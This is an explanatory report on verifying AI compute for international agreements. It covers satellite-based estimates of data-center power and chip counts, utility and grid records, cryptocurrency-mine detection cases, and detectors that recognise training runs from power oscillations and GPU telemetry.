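Epoch AI warns that a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the unit. Errors so far have been smaller. The model was almost exactly right in the two cases where the researchers learned the true cooling capacity. In the others, it gave 77% to 118% of a separate estimate, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips.

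That range is probably too optimistic, because the researchers had adjusted the model to fit the same reference values. A safer guide is the factor of 1.4 that covers about four in five of their estimates. If they estimate a site at 100 MW, there is about a four in five chance that the true figure is between 71 and 140 MW.

The largest known error came from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers on the building for evaporative cooling towers, and the model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW. A condenser fan removes much less heat than a cooling tower fan of the same size, because the tower also evaporates water. The researchers knew that 1.5 GW was too much for a building of that size, and later learned what the units were. They could easily miss a similar mistake that made an 80 MW building look like 130 MW.

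Combining several kinds of evidence reduces the risk. Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power for each building at OpenAI's Abilene site, based on direct reports, the cooling equipment and the chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

### From megawatts to chips

The last step converts IT power into a number of chips, which depends on the type of chip, but images don't show the type. Unless the operator has disclosed it, Epoch AI assumes the building holds whatever chips the owner was acquiring about three months before it opened. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two generations of Google's TPUs, and for a Microsoft building that opened by mid-2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200.

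A building's opening date can therefore change the result a lot, as it does for the three Omaha buildings. The method also assumes that the owner put its newest chips in its newest building, and a company might have reasons not to.

### How much of the world's computing the database covers

When 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* described the project in November 2025, the database covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide. By September 16, 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 44%, across 86 sites. The rise from 15% is clear, but the latest estimate, 46%, has such a wide interval that coverage may not have grown since September.

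Satellites did not improve much that year, so most of the rise probably came from researchers following up more leads and from very large new sites coming into use. This suggests that staff time and documents limited the database more than image quality did.

Epoch AI also deliberately leaves out some sites. With a few exceptions, it includes only data centers that began operating in 2024 or later, and it acknowledges that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to significant computing. The commercial tracker that Everlyn and colleagues describe is much broader, with over 5,000 facilities outside China and more than 1,000 inside it, but it covers data centers of every kind, and only paying customers can see most of its data.

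Coverage also differs from a detection rate. Measuring a detection rate would require searching an area without leads and comparing the results with a full list of the sites there. The database can't be used for this, since sites generally entered it because somebody had already written about them.

### The 10 MW limit and the evidence for it

The closest thing to a test of detection is a 2025 project by Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, who used an image classifier to recognize data centers and checked its answers against facilities of known power capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier recognized every facility above 10 MW and missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

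This is the main evidence for the claim that satellite searches become unreliable below about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100e. The claim is physically plausible because smaller sites use the same rooftop chillers as hospitals and hotels, but the measurement behind it is weak.

A classifier that recognized half of all small sites would still miss four out of four about 6% of the time, so these four misses are strong evidence only against detection rates well above one half. The classifier also examined no facilities between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range, not necessarily at 10 MW.

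The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten give the percentage without the number of facilities behind it. If a classifier recognizes a share q of all large sites, the chance that it recognizes every one of n sites is

q^n

The lowest detection rate q that is reasonably consistent with a perfect score is the one that would produce a perfect score 5% of the time. That rate is 74% for 10 sites, 90% for 30, and 97% for 100. If Clymer tested only ten large sites, a classifier that misses a quarter of large sites on average could have produced the same result.

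A search also depends on how often the classifier mistakes other buildings for data centers. Suppose a country has a million large buildings, of which 1,000 are data centers above 10 MW, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would produce about 10,000 false alarms, ten for every real site. Analysts could remove many of them by checking more detailed images, permits and electricity records. Baker and colleagues expect satellite and infrared images to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

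Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100e depends on this single analysis. They argue that one study is enough to show that detection is possible at that size, but not to establish the smallest detectable size. Intelligence agencies may already do better, with sharper images and other sources to compare them with. Image-recognition software has also improved since 2025, which could lower the limit if the classifier was the problem but would help less if small data centers look like other buildings from above. The Federation of American Scientists still regards automated searching as mostly conceptual, since it would need a large collection of training images and a way to tell data centers from other industrial buildings.

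Ten megawatts is therefore a reasonable working limit for sites whose owners are not hiding them, and deliberate concealment raises it.

### Telling whether a site is running

A finished building may stand empty for months while its owner waits for chips or power, but ordinary satellite photographs sometimes show that a site is in use. A satellite records red, green and blue light at slightly different moments, so a moving fan blade appears in a different place in each color and leaves colored smears. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats these smears, and cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings with 133 MW of IT power were operating. Water vapor above a cooling tower is another sign that a site is in use.

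Satellite images give only a range of dates for when a building began full operation. At Horinger, on March 5, 2026, Epoch AI saw a crane over Building 4 and no vapor above its cooling towers. On May 12 the fans were turning, so full operation could have started at any time in the ten weeks between.

Thermal images show how warm surfaces are, because warmer surfaces give off more infrared radiation. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal images from space, published one with 3.5-meter pixels of a very large data center in Rockdale, Texas. It shows which rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards were warm, so an analyst can tell the active parts of the site from the dormant ones. SatVu launched a satellite with this resolution, HotSat-2, on March 30, 2026. According to DataCentreNews UK, the company can take images by day or night, and a future group of satellites could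 photograph a site up to 20 times a day.

The Rockdale site belongs to a bitcoin mining company, and its chips have nothing to do with AI. The image is good evidence that thermal sensors can show whether a large site is running, but they can't show what computation it is doing.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that repeated thermal images could help identify data centers, because chips that run and need cooling around the clock keep a building's temperature within a narrow range. An office warms up in the morning and cools at night, but a factory that never shuts down could look much like a data center in these images.

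Nobody appears to have published a measured detection limit for thermal images. SatVu's release gives no figure for the smallest site its sensor can pick out, and one of the largest data centers in the United States is an easy target. A rough calculation gives some idea of the limit. Suppose a 10 MW site has five air-cooled chillers, each covering 30 square meters, with tops 10°C warmer than their surroundings. Together they cover 150 square meters. The thermal sensors on the American Landsat 8 and 9 satellites, whose images are free, have pixels 100 meters on a side, or 10,000 square meters. The chillers would fill 1.5% of one pixel and raise its average temperature by

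0.015 × 10°C = 0.15°C

That is less than the ordinary difference between a dark roof and a pale one, so the site would be hard to distinguish from its neighbors. A 100 MW building with 50 such chillers inside a single pixel would raise the pixel's measured temperature by 1.5°C, which an analyst might notice. Landsat could thus help show whether a known large building is running, but it would be a poor way to look for small ones.

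With 3.5-meter pixels, the five chillers of the 10 MW site would cover about 12 pixels and stand out clearly. Even a single chiller at a 1 MW site would cover two or three. The sensor can detect equipment of that size, but it is hard to tell the site from a hotel with the same chiller on its roof. Winter images might help, since a hotel needs little cooling on a freezing night, while a data center needs nearly as much as usual. No one has publicly tested this.

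### Checking public claims against images

In October 2024, Khazna Data Centers, a company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW AI data center in the emirate of Ajman. The Federation of American Scientists compared the company's statements with free satellite images. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows the site's outline and disturbed ground, so the company had broken ground as it said.

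On April 21, 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but satellite images show unfinished foundations on April 3 and some steel still missing in late August. The Federation of American Scientists allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also said at first that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but workers were still installing the roof in November. By then Khazna had moved the completion of the first phase to December 2026, so the images confirmed a delay that the company had already admitted. They were more useful to outsiders for checking the claim about steel.

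Aerial photographs showed a possible permit violation at xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis. The company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but a photography flight on March 31, 2025, found 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12. The Federation of American Scientists calls the 35 turbines a clear violation and argues that a satellite could have counted them just as well.

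The same study estimated the power supply at Colossus from its substations. The local utility had published the capacities of two of them, 8 and 150 MW. A third looked about the same size as the larger one, suggesting another 150 MW, which matched the utility's announcement that xAI would receive a further 150 MW. Estimates from the cooling equipment were less precise. Epoch AI's calculations ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW. Neither result is a fully independent check on Epoch AI's method, because the study's author had worked on the satellite images for Epoch AI's database.

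Counting the buildings at Huawei's Horinger campus would overestimate its computing capacity, and satellite images of the cooling equipment show why. Crews began clearing land for the campus's three zones at the same time in October 2023 and put up nearly identical three-story buildings in each. But Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, found far fewer cooling towers in the North zone than in the others. One building there had three towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbor had no visible cooling equipment. They concluded that the North zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips, since modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average.

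That left four buildings, for which the cooling model gave 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI then multiplied by 76%, the reported share of rack space in use in the wider Horinger district:

286 MW × 0.76 = 217 MW

One of the four was not yet running. The other three had 170 MW of IT power, and Cottier and Bye estimated from Huawei's chip sales that they contained about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these chips amount to 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

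Only the 286 MW came from images. The rack figure came from a public report and the chip types from sales estimates, and both strongly affect the estimate of computing capacity. An analyst who assumed that the 170 MW supplied Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at 0.83 kW per H100e, would have estimated about 205,000 H100e, which is 2.5 times the published figure and well outside its interval.

One report suggests that the Horinger campus could grow to as many as 50 buildings. In satellite images from August 2026, Epoch AI saw one new building under construction, which it expects to open in early 2028, and no work on another planned building. The images can't rule out future expansion, but they showed no construction on that scale.

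### What no image shows

The heat, vapor and turning fans at a data center all come from its power use, and chips doing very different jobs can use the same power. The moving fans at Eagle Mountain are consistent with Meta pretraining a new model, running reinforcement learning, or answering questions from users of its apps. It is also unclear what Horinger is used for, since Cottier and Bye note that Huawei's documents describe the company's servers as designed mainly for both training and inference with large models.

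Satellite images are also poor at identifying who uses a data center. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks that entry as speculative, and contracts between owners and tenants are often secret.

Satellite images do not always show which buildings belong together. Fiber-optic cables run underground, so an image of two neighboring buildings does not show whether they could be used for the same run. Epoch AI counts buildings that share an owner or operator as one data center if they are less than about 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them.

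More frequent thermal images would probably not show whether a site is training a model or serving users. A large training run repeats its cycle about once a second, and even 20 images a day would be more than an hour apart. Comparing heat by day and night is also unreliable. A site serving chatbots might give off less heat at night, when fewer people use them, but its operator can fill the quiet hours with other work. A training site might also give off less heat at night, because cooler air lets its fans slow down.

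The size of a run makes little difference either. Satellite images would not reveal a fine-tuning job on eight chips at the Abilene campus, and they would not distinguish a pretraining run that filled the campus from a busy day of inference. Cursor trained Composer 2 on AI chips in three regions, and satellite images of each data center would at most have shown a building in normal operation.

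## What grid and utility records show

Electricity records can reveal a data center that looks like an ordinary warehouse from above. Utilities meter each customer's electricity use for billing, and 10,000 AI chips draw megawatts in any building. But few people can see these records, which show how much power a customer uses and not what it is for.

### Who can see a site's electricity use

In the United States, a local utility usually delivers a data center's power and bills for it. A regional grid operator balances supply and demand on the high-voltage lines that feed the utility. PJM, the largest grid operator, serves all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, and ERCOT serves most of Texas. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission, state commissions oversee most utilities, and the Energy Information Administration (EIA) collects national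 statistics.

| Who | What they can see | How often, typically |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Each customer's use | Every 15 minutes to an hour with modern meters, monthly with older ones |
| Grid operator | Flows through substations and power lines | Every few seconds |
| Regulators and EIA | Output of power plants, regional demand, connection requests | Hourly to yearly |
| Outside observer | Published regional totals, permits and filings | Hourly for regional totals |

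A grid operator may know little about a single customer. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) criticizes PJM's rules for not requiring hourly forecasts or automatic readings from large loads. The order also raises the possibility of using faster instruments, since conventional ones can miss abrupt changes in a data center's power use.

Outsiders see much less because the published hourly figures cover whole regions, where demand swings by thousands of megawatts in a day, so a 10 MW site can't be picked out. Truthout's *Crypto Mining May Use More Electricity Than the Entire State of Washington* reports that private contracts with utilities often hide how much power large cryptocurrency mines use. To get grid data, a foreign government would need the utility's cooperation or, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, espionage.

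### A load that barely changes overnight

Most commercial buildings use far more electricity by day than by night, while a data center's use stays high around the clock. Utilities describe this steadiness with the load factor:

load factor = energy used in a month ÷ (peak power × hours in the month)

A data center that peaks at 10 MW and uses 6,900 megawatt-hours in a 730-hour month has a load factor (average power divided by peak power) of 95%. An office complex that draws 10 MW for twelve hours each weekday and 3 MW the rest of the time has a load factor of about 55%. Large customers' bills usually show both peak power and total energy, so a utility can calculate load factor without a modern meter. Readings every 15 minutes also show how demand changes over the day, but they average out the second-by-second pattern that might identify training.

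Other customers also have high load factors. Koopmanschap and Barten list cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold-storage warehouses and factories that run continuously, such as smelters and paper mills.

Power use during price spikes might help distinguish cryptocurrency mines from AI sites. Many miners cut their use when wholesale prices rise, because mining is profitable only when electricity is cheap. AI developers have more reason to keep their expensive chips running. This difference would shrink if more AI sites agreed to reduce their use at times of high demand in exchange for a faster grid connection, an arrangement ERCOT now offers.

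### What a large new customer has to disclose

A utility learns about a large data center before it opens, because engineers have to check whether the lines and substations can carry the load. Regulators are now deciding what else the customer must reveal, and to whom.

In its order to PJM, FERC suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak of at least 50 MW at a single site, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. FERC asks PJM either to defend its existing rules or to propose better ones. Under FERC's suggested changes, applicants would describe the load's characteristics and report any similar request they have pending for the same customer. These findings are preliminary, and the final threshold may differ. The Energy Department's October 2025 proposal, which began the process, used a 20 MW threshold. Hissom, a utility accountant, still used that figure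 to describe the orders FERC sent to all six regional grid operators in June 2026.

Federal rules for connecting large loads to the grid remain unsettled. FERC rejected a PJM proposal to cut power to large customers that lacked matching new generation, partly because it intruded on the states' authority (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). On November 16 the major grid operators filed new proposals. PJM's would study large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026).

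Texas has set a higher threshold for large loads. As introduced, Senate Bill 6 put it at 75 MW unless the state regulator found a lower figure necessary. Mondaq's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* describes a proposed rule that would apply to new connections of 75 MW and to expansions that cross that threshold. Customers would have to disclose similar requests elsewhere and prove that they control the land. They would also have to disclose backup generators able to supply at least half their demand, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. A later draft of the bill barred utilities from sharing what they learn about duplicate requests with anyone except the regulator and the grid operator.

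These requirements would help officials tell real projects from speculative ones and keep the grid stable. They concern the electrical load, so a customer could meet them without saying whether its chips will train models or serve users.

The thresholds are also high compared with the power a run needs. A 50 MW site filled with Blackwell chips has about 50,000 H100e. At 35% utilization, it could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 33 days and a 10^27 FLOP run in 11 months. A developer could stay just below the threshold and still train a frontier model, although the local utility would know about the load.

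Connection requests are a poor guide to what companies will build. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported in June 2026 that requests in ERCOT's queue totaled 438 GW, almost as much as the average demand of the entire United States, which EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) puts at about 450 GW. Developers often ask several utilities to connect the same project, and some have no firm plans. Howland's *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (2026) reports that the Energy Department has argued for continuously tracking whether each project enters service, shrinks or falls through. The department wants this tracking to charge the right customers for new power plants, but it would also help an inspector.

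### How many similar loads exist at each size

The best-known counts of data centers by power come from a 2023 survey by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. Koopmanschap and Barten use the survey to judge how easily a hidden site could blend in. It gives no count at 1 MW, so the table's figure for that size assumes that the number of data centers grows by the same factor each time the size falls tenfold.

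| Steady load | Computing capacity | Data centers worldwide, 2023 | Other customers with similar loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 MW | 10,000 H100e | 335 to 1,325 | Smelters, chip factories, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses |
| Above 1 MW | 1,000 H100e | Roughly 1,800 to 6,300 | Hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges |
| Above 100 kW | 100 H100e | 10,000 to 30,000 | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration or 24-hour operations |

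The range for sites above 10 MW is a 70% confidence interval. It is probably too low, because the survey missed many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves, and developers have built a great deal since 2023.

A utility can hardly overlook a 10 MW customer. The customer draws as much power as about 8,300 homes and takes up roughly all the capacity of a local distribution line, so the utility's engineers would have planned the connection. But they could not tell from the meter whether the customer ran AI chips, mined bitcoin or refined metal.

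Dividing a site's power draw by its floor area narrows down what the site could be. A 10 MW site in a 2,000-square-meter building uses 5,000 watts per square meter, while an office might average 20. To match the office's average, the site would need 500,000 square meters, more than the combined floor area of all 18 buildings of the proposed Project Bolt campus in Pennsylvania. A 100 kW installation would need only 5,000 square meters, the size of an ordinary warehouse. At 10 MW, this ratio can rule out offices and shops, but not cryptocurrency mines or other industrial users with high power density.

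A 100 kW load is not unusual in size or steadiness. Koopmanschap and Barten say the United States has millions of such customers, but their source counts buildings, not electrical loads. Two million customers drawing 100 kW around the clock would use 200 GW, or 44% of average American demand. That is more than all commercial customers use together, so the real number is probably in the hundreds of thousands. Investigating every one of them would still be an enormous amount of work for a utility.

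Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that electricity monitoring works for sites with 100,000 H100e, works partly at 10,000 and 1,000, and fails at 100. If the operator hides the site, they expect it to work only partly even at 100,000. These are judgments based on the number of similar loads, since nobody has tested how many data centers a utility could identify from its own records.

### Cryptocurrency mining as a test case

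Cryptocurrency mines are the closest thing to a real test of detection. Like AI data centers, they hold thousands of specialized chips that run day and night, and governments have tried to find them for years.

The EIA started by searching documents for cryptocurrency mines, much as Epoch AI did for data centers. By early 2024 it had identified 137 mines in the United States from trade publications, company reports, news articles, internet searches and miners' replies to members of Congress. It had maximum power figures for 101 of them, totaling 10,275 MW, an average of about 100 MW. It had both location and capacity for only 52.

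The EIA said that bitcoin mines are hard to identify among millions of electricity customers, and that operators move their machines to wherever power is cheap. Using Cambridge University's estimates of worldwide bitcoin mining, it calculated that American mines used between 25 and 91 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.6% to 2.3% of the country's electricity. If the EIA can't measure a whole industry more precisely than that, its data will not reveal one extra 10 MW site.

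The agency then planned a mandatory monthly survey of miners but discontinued it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) still relies on the 2024 map and warns that the map is not a complete inventory. Two bills before Congress would require more regular data from mines and data centers.

Utilities that look for illegal cryptocurrency mines have found much smaller sites. In 2024, Paraguay's state utility, ANDE, seized more than 1,000 mining machines in the town of Quiindy. The machines drew power through a transformer rated at 3,150 kilovolt-amperes, enough for about 3 MW. According to CriptoNoticias (2024), a Spanish-language news site, a resident had complained repeatedly about power cuts, and ANDE's operations center confirmed unusually high consumption in the town. ANDE's president, Félix Sosa, said the center had detected 90% of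 the cases that year. CriptoNoticias reported a later count of 71 MW disconnected in 23 raids, an average of about 3 MW each. At one of the largest mines, with 2,738 machines and 7,150 kilovolt-amperes of transformers, a drone with a thermal camera also photographed the buildings.

The 90% figure describes how ANDE found the mines it raided, so it doesn't show what share of all illegal mines ANDE found. Joaquín Morinigo, a Bitcoin specialist, also alleged that ANDE employees took bribes to install the connections. Whether or not that is true, an agreement between states would face a more serious version of the problem, because a government trying to hide a data center might own the utility that keeps the records.

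Malaysian cases are smaller still. The national utility, Tenaga Nasional, found stolen electricity at 14,489 premises between 2020 and 2025 and lost RM5.14 billion, mostly to cryptocurrency mining, according to The Star's *Power theft from crypto mining cost TNB RM5.14bil since 2020* (2025). The government gave no sizes in kilowatts, but the average loss was RM355,000 per site. At an assumed price of RM0.40 per kilowatt-hour, that equals roughly 890,000 kilowatt-hours, or about 100 kW for a year. A mine that ran for only three months would have drawn about 400 kW.

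Tenaga Nasional keeps a database of suspected premises and is trying out meters on neighborhood transformers, as Eng reports in *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told*. These meters record all the electricity a group of customers receives. If the customers' own meters add up to much less, after allowing for losses in the wires, somebody is probably stealing electricity. Smart meters detected 5,133 thefts from 2021 to 2025, according to The Star's *More than 5,000 electricity theft cases detected through Smart Meters* (2026). Those thefts cost RM41 million, about RM8,000 each, so most were probably far smaller than the typical mine.

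The Malaysian and Paraguayan cases show that a utility can find loads of 100 kW to 3 MW, well below the 10 MW at which satellite searches become unreliable. But those mines were stealing electricity, and were detected through missing payments, tampered meters or overloaded equipment. If an AI developer paid its bills, its transformer and customer meter readings would match, and a 100 kW cluster would appear in the records as an ordinary commercial customer with a steady load.

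### Sites that generate their own electricity

A site with its own power plant may hardly appear in utility records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid generation a fairly easy way to hide from electricity monitoring at any scale, and Wasil and colleagues point out that an operator could put a data center inside a power plant.

Plant statistics can sometimes make up for the missing utility records. The EIA knew from press and company reports that cryptocurrency miners had moved into five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania. Its routine survey of power plants showed that the five plants' combined output rose sharply from 2021 and that a growing share of the electricity was used on site. Analysts could look for the same pattern at other plants. It would be clearest at plants that had previously run well below capacity, as these five had, and might not show at a large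 plant already running near capacity.

Loads that share a connection with a power plant fall partly under separate rules. FERC's proposed 50 MW definition excludes them because FERC is handling them in another case. Texas adopted a rule for large loads beside existing plants, *Net Metering Arrangements Involving a Large Load Customer*, in April 2026.

A site that generates its own power from fuel needs a fuel supplier. A 10 MW data center running on diesel generators uses 240,000 kilowatt-hours a day. At about 4 kilowatt-hours per liter, it needs 60,000 liters of diesel, or about two large tanker trucks, every day. Gas turbines with 35% efficiency would need about 65,000 cubic meters of natural gas a day. If that gas comes by pipeline, the gas company has a record of the site even though the electric utility does not. A 100 kW installation would need only 600 liters of diesel a day, and one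 small truck could deliver a week's supply.

Some sites need no delivered electricity or fuel. The EIA describes bitcoin mines beside gas wells, where generators burn methane that the well's owner would otherwise flare. An AI cluster could use the same arrangement, though it would need a better data connection.

Air permits are often the easiest evidence to obtain in the United States, but turbines can be on site before a permit is approved. At xAI's first Memphis site, a flight found 35 turbines about three months before the county health department approved a permit for 15. Carbon dioxide emissions are harder to use as evidence, and they are a better check on gigawatt sites than on small ones. The 10 MW diesel site would emit about 160 tonnes a day, roughly a thirtieth as much as a 500 MW gas plant.

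On-site generation may become too common to be suspicious. The PRICE Act, a bill described by the Congressional Research Service, would require data centers above a certain size to generate all the electricity they use.

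## Recognizing training from a site's power draw

Most post-training needs no new building. A fine-tuning job on 256 chips fits easily into a data center that analysts have already found, so an inspector there needs to know what the chips are doing. The inspector can't determine this from total electricity use, but second-to-second changes in power draw are more informative.

### Why training power rises and falls

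The chips in a large training run alternate between computing, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results. Most of their arithmetic units are idle during the exchange, so power drops until the next batch of data starts. No chip can continue until the exchange ends, which keeps the whole cluster nearly synchronized.

When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, power use across the data center jumped by tens of megawatts at a time, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) cites grid-monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations near 1 hertz (Hz), or one cycle a second.

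The swings are large because the chips' power draw changes at the same time. If 10,000 chips all draw 250 watts less at once during the exchange, the site's load falls by 2.5 MW. If each chip varied on its own schedule, most of the variations would cancel, and the total would typically change by only 25 kW, which is 250 watts times √10,000.

Inference has no such exchange between batches. The software that serves a chatbot adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step, so the work keeps changing. A chip also draws more power while it processes a prompt than while it generates an answer, because generation is limited more by memory speed. Power therefore fluctuates during inference, but not at one steady frequency.

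In *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a dataset of power recordings from real GPUs, power draw swings repeatedly during serving as the model alternates between reading prompts and writing responses. During fine-tuning, it drops deeply each time the software pauses to save a copy of the model.

### How the detector works

Kimpson and colleagues built a detector for the once-a-second cycle in their October 2026 paper. They had no recordings from a real data center, so they began with a model of one, adapted from Ko and Zhu's. Each training cycle lasts

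T = 1 ÷ (f₀ × (1 + ξ))

Here f₀ is the run's basic frequency, between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, and ξ is a random number, typically around 0.1 in size, that slightly lengthens or shortens each cycle. Power stays near its peak for 55% to 80% of the cycle and is about 30% lower for the rest. The frequency also drifts, since one overheating chip or congested link can slow the whole run for hours.

The modeled site uses 90% of its AI power for one large training run and the rest for eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs. The comparison site has the same eight jobs but runs inference instead of the large training run. Kimpson and colleagues deliberately made the inference power fluctuate more than training power at the frequencies of interest, so a detector can't succeed just by measuring how much the power varies.

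The detector analyzes five minutes of readings from a power meter. It cuts them into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates how strongly the power oscillates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. The result is a spectrogram, a chart of frequency against time in which a steady cycle appears as a bright line. For frequency k in frame j, the software then calculates the contrast

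L(k, j) = ln S(k, j) − ln M(j)

where S is the strength of the oscillation and M is the median strength in that frame. A frequency of ordinary strength has a contrast of 0, and one 7.4 times as strong has a contrast of 2. Dividing by the median in this way keeps a general rise in power from looking like a line.

Because the line wanders, the software searches for the best path across the chart, with one frequency for each frame. Its score is

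V = (1 ÷ N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ × Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

The terms are as follows:

- kⱼ is the path's position in frame j, counted in frequency steps of 0.0625 Hz.
- The first sum adds up the contrast along the path, so it is large when the path follows a bright line.
- The second sum counts how many steps the path moves between one frame and the next. The penalty λ, set to 1, is the cost of each step.
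- "Max" means that the software keeps the highest-scoring of all possible paths.
- N is the number of frames. Dividing by it makes recordings of different lengths comparable.

Suppose a training run leaves a line with a contrast of 2 in all 36 frames, and the line moves by one step ten times. Its score is (72 − 10) ÷ 36, or about 1.7. In an inference recording, the path can gain contrast by jumping between random bright spots, but every jump lowers the score. One simulated inference recording scored 0.73.

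The last step is to set the threshold score above which the detector reports training. Kimpson and colleagues scored many simulated recordings of the comparison site and chose the value that only 1% of them exceeded, about 0.91.

### Results on simulated data

With a suitable meter and at the 1% false-alarm rate, the detector caught all of the large training runs when the frequency typically drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% at 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tested. A simpler test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% at 0.4 Hz, so the method depends on tracking the frequency as it drifts.

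These percentages come from 200 recordings of each kind. A detector with a true detection rate of 98.5% would still get a perfect score on 200 recordings about 5% of the time, so the detection rate is fairly well established for the simulated site. The false-alarm rate is less certain because it comes from about two false alarms in 200 recordings, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.1% and 3.6%.

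Even 1% would be too high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a site that ran only permitted work would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows. They work out p, the share of inference recordings that score at least as high as the window, and convert it to

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

A window with p = 0.01 gives 5, and an ordinary one gives less than 1. The software multiplies the results and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 comparison recordings gives about 35, so two such windows, or ten minutes of obvious training, are enough to raise an alarm. This test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

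The meter has to take at least two readings a second, and each reading can average over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second cut it to 32%, because the high and low parts of a one-second cycle cancel. Many meters also filter out fast changes before taking a reading, and these meters would need about 3.4 readings a second. Utility billing meters are too slow, as are the grid operator's readings, which come every few seconds, so the method needs its own meter and can't find unknown sites.

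How well the detector would work at a real site is unknown, because all of these recordings are simulated. The training half of the model uses published measurements, but companies keep facility-scale recordings private, and Ko and Zhu could compare their model with real sites only in general terms. Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference half themselves and have not checked it against measurements. They also recorded a single A100, an older Nvidia GPU, but this doesn't show how well the detector would work at a site, because a single chip has no others to wait for and the training cycle changed its power by only about 0.4%. They plan a test on many GPUs with an external meter.

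Workloads other than training can also have a regular power cycle. In a separate test, Kimpson and colleagues tried five non-training loads, including a non-AI program with a similar cycle, the power controller on a GPU, and chatbot requests that arrived in regular bursts. Their software classified each one as training in at least 97% of recordings. An alarm is therefore evidence of a regular cycle, and an inspector would still have to find its cause. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that inspectors could keep a list of known steady signals for each site, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for the signals their own instruments produce.

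Training may also become harder to recognize at the site's main meter as companies smooth their power draw to protect the grid. Sudden swings can damage generators, and *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites recommendations that grid-connection rules limit oscillating loads. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a rack with batteries and filters that smooth its demand. When power in the prototype rack dropped by 80%, its draw from the grid changed gradually over tens of seconds. An inspector could still put a meter between the batteries and the chips, but if the batteries are inside the rack, the meter would have to be too.

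### Measurements nearer the chip

A sensor on an individual GPU avoids some of these problems, because it can pick up parts of the training cycle that do not depend on other chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, of which 510 were of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI work or an idle chip. The training and inference recordings covered 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion weights.

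The software sorted the recordings into the three groups with 97% accuracy, including for models that were not in the data used to build it. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. The clearest sign of training was the step where the chip adjusts the weights. Memory speed limits that step, so the chip's current is quieter than during the forward and backward passes, and inference has no equivalent. Keeping only one reading in 256 made little difference, so the result did not depend on extremely fast sampling.

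Nvidia GPUs already report their power draw, temperature, memory use and similar quantities. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine of these counters, read once a second, to detect training without added hardware. Its dataset covers 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours in total, on nine types of GPU from a laptop chip to the B200. The software distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. On ordinary jobs from a type of GPU it had not been trained on, its accuracy was at least 99.4%.

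The operator controls the software that reports the counters, so Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs tamper-resistant hardware before an inspector could rely on it. A current probe belongs to the inspector, but somebody has to attach it to the chip's cable and guard it.

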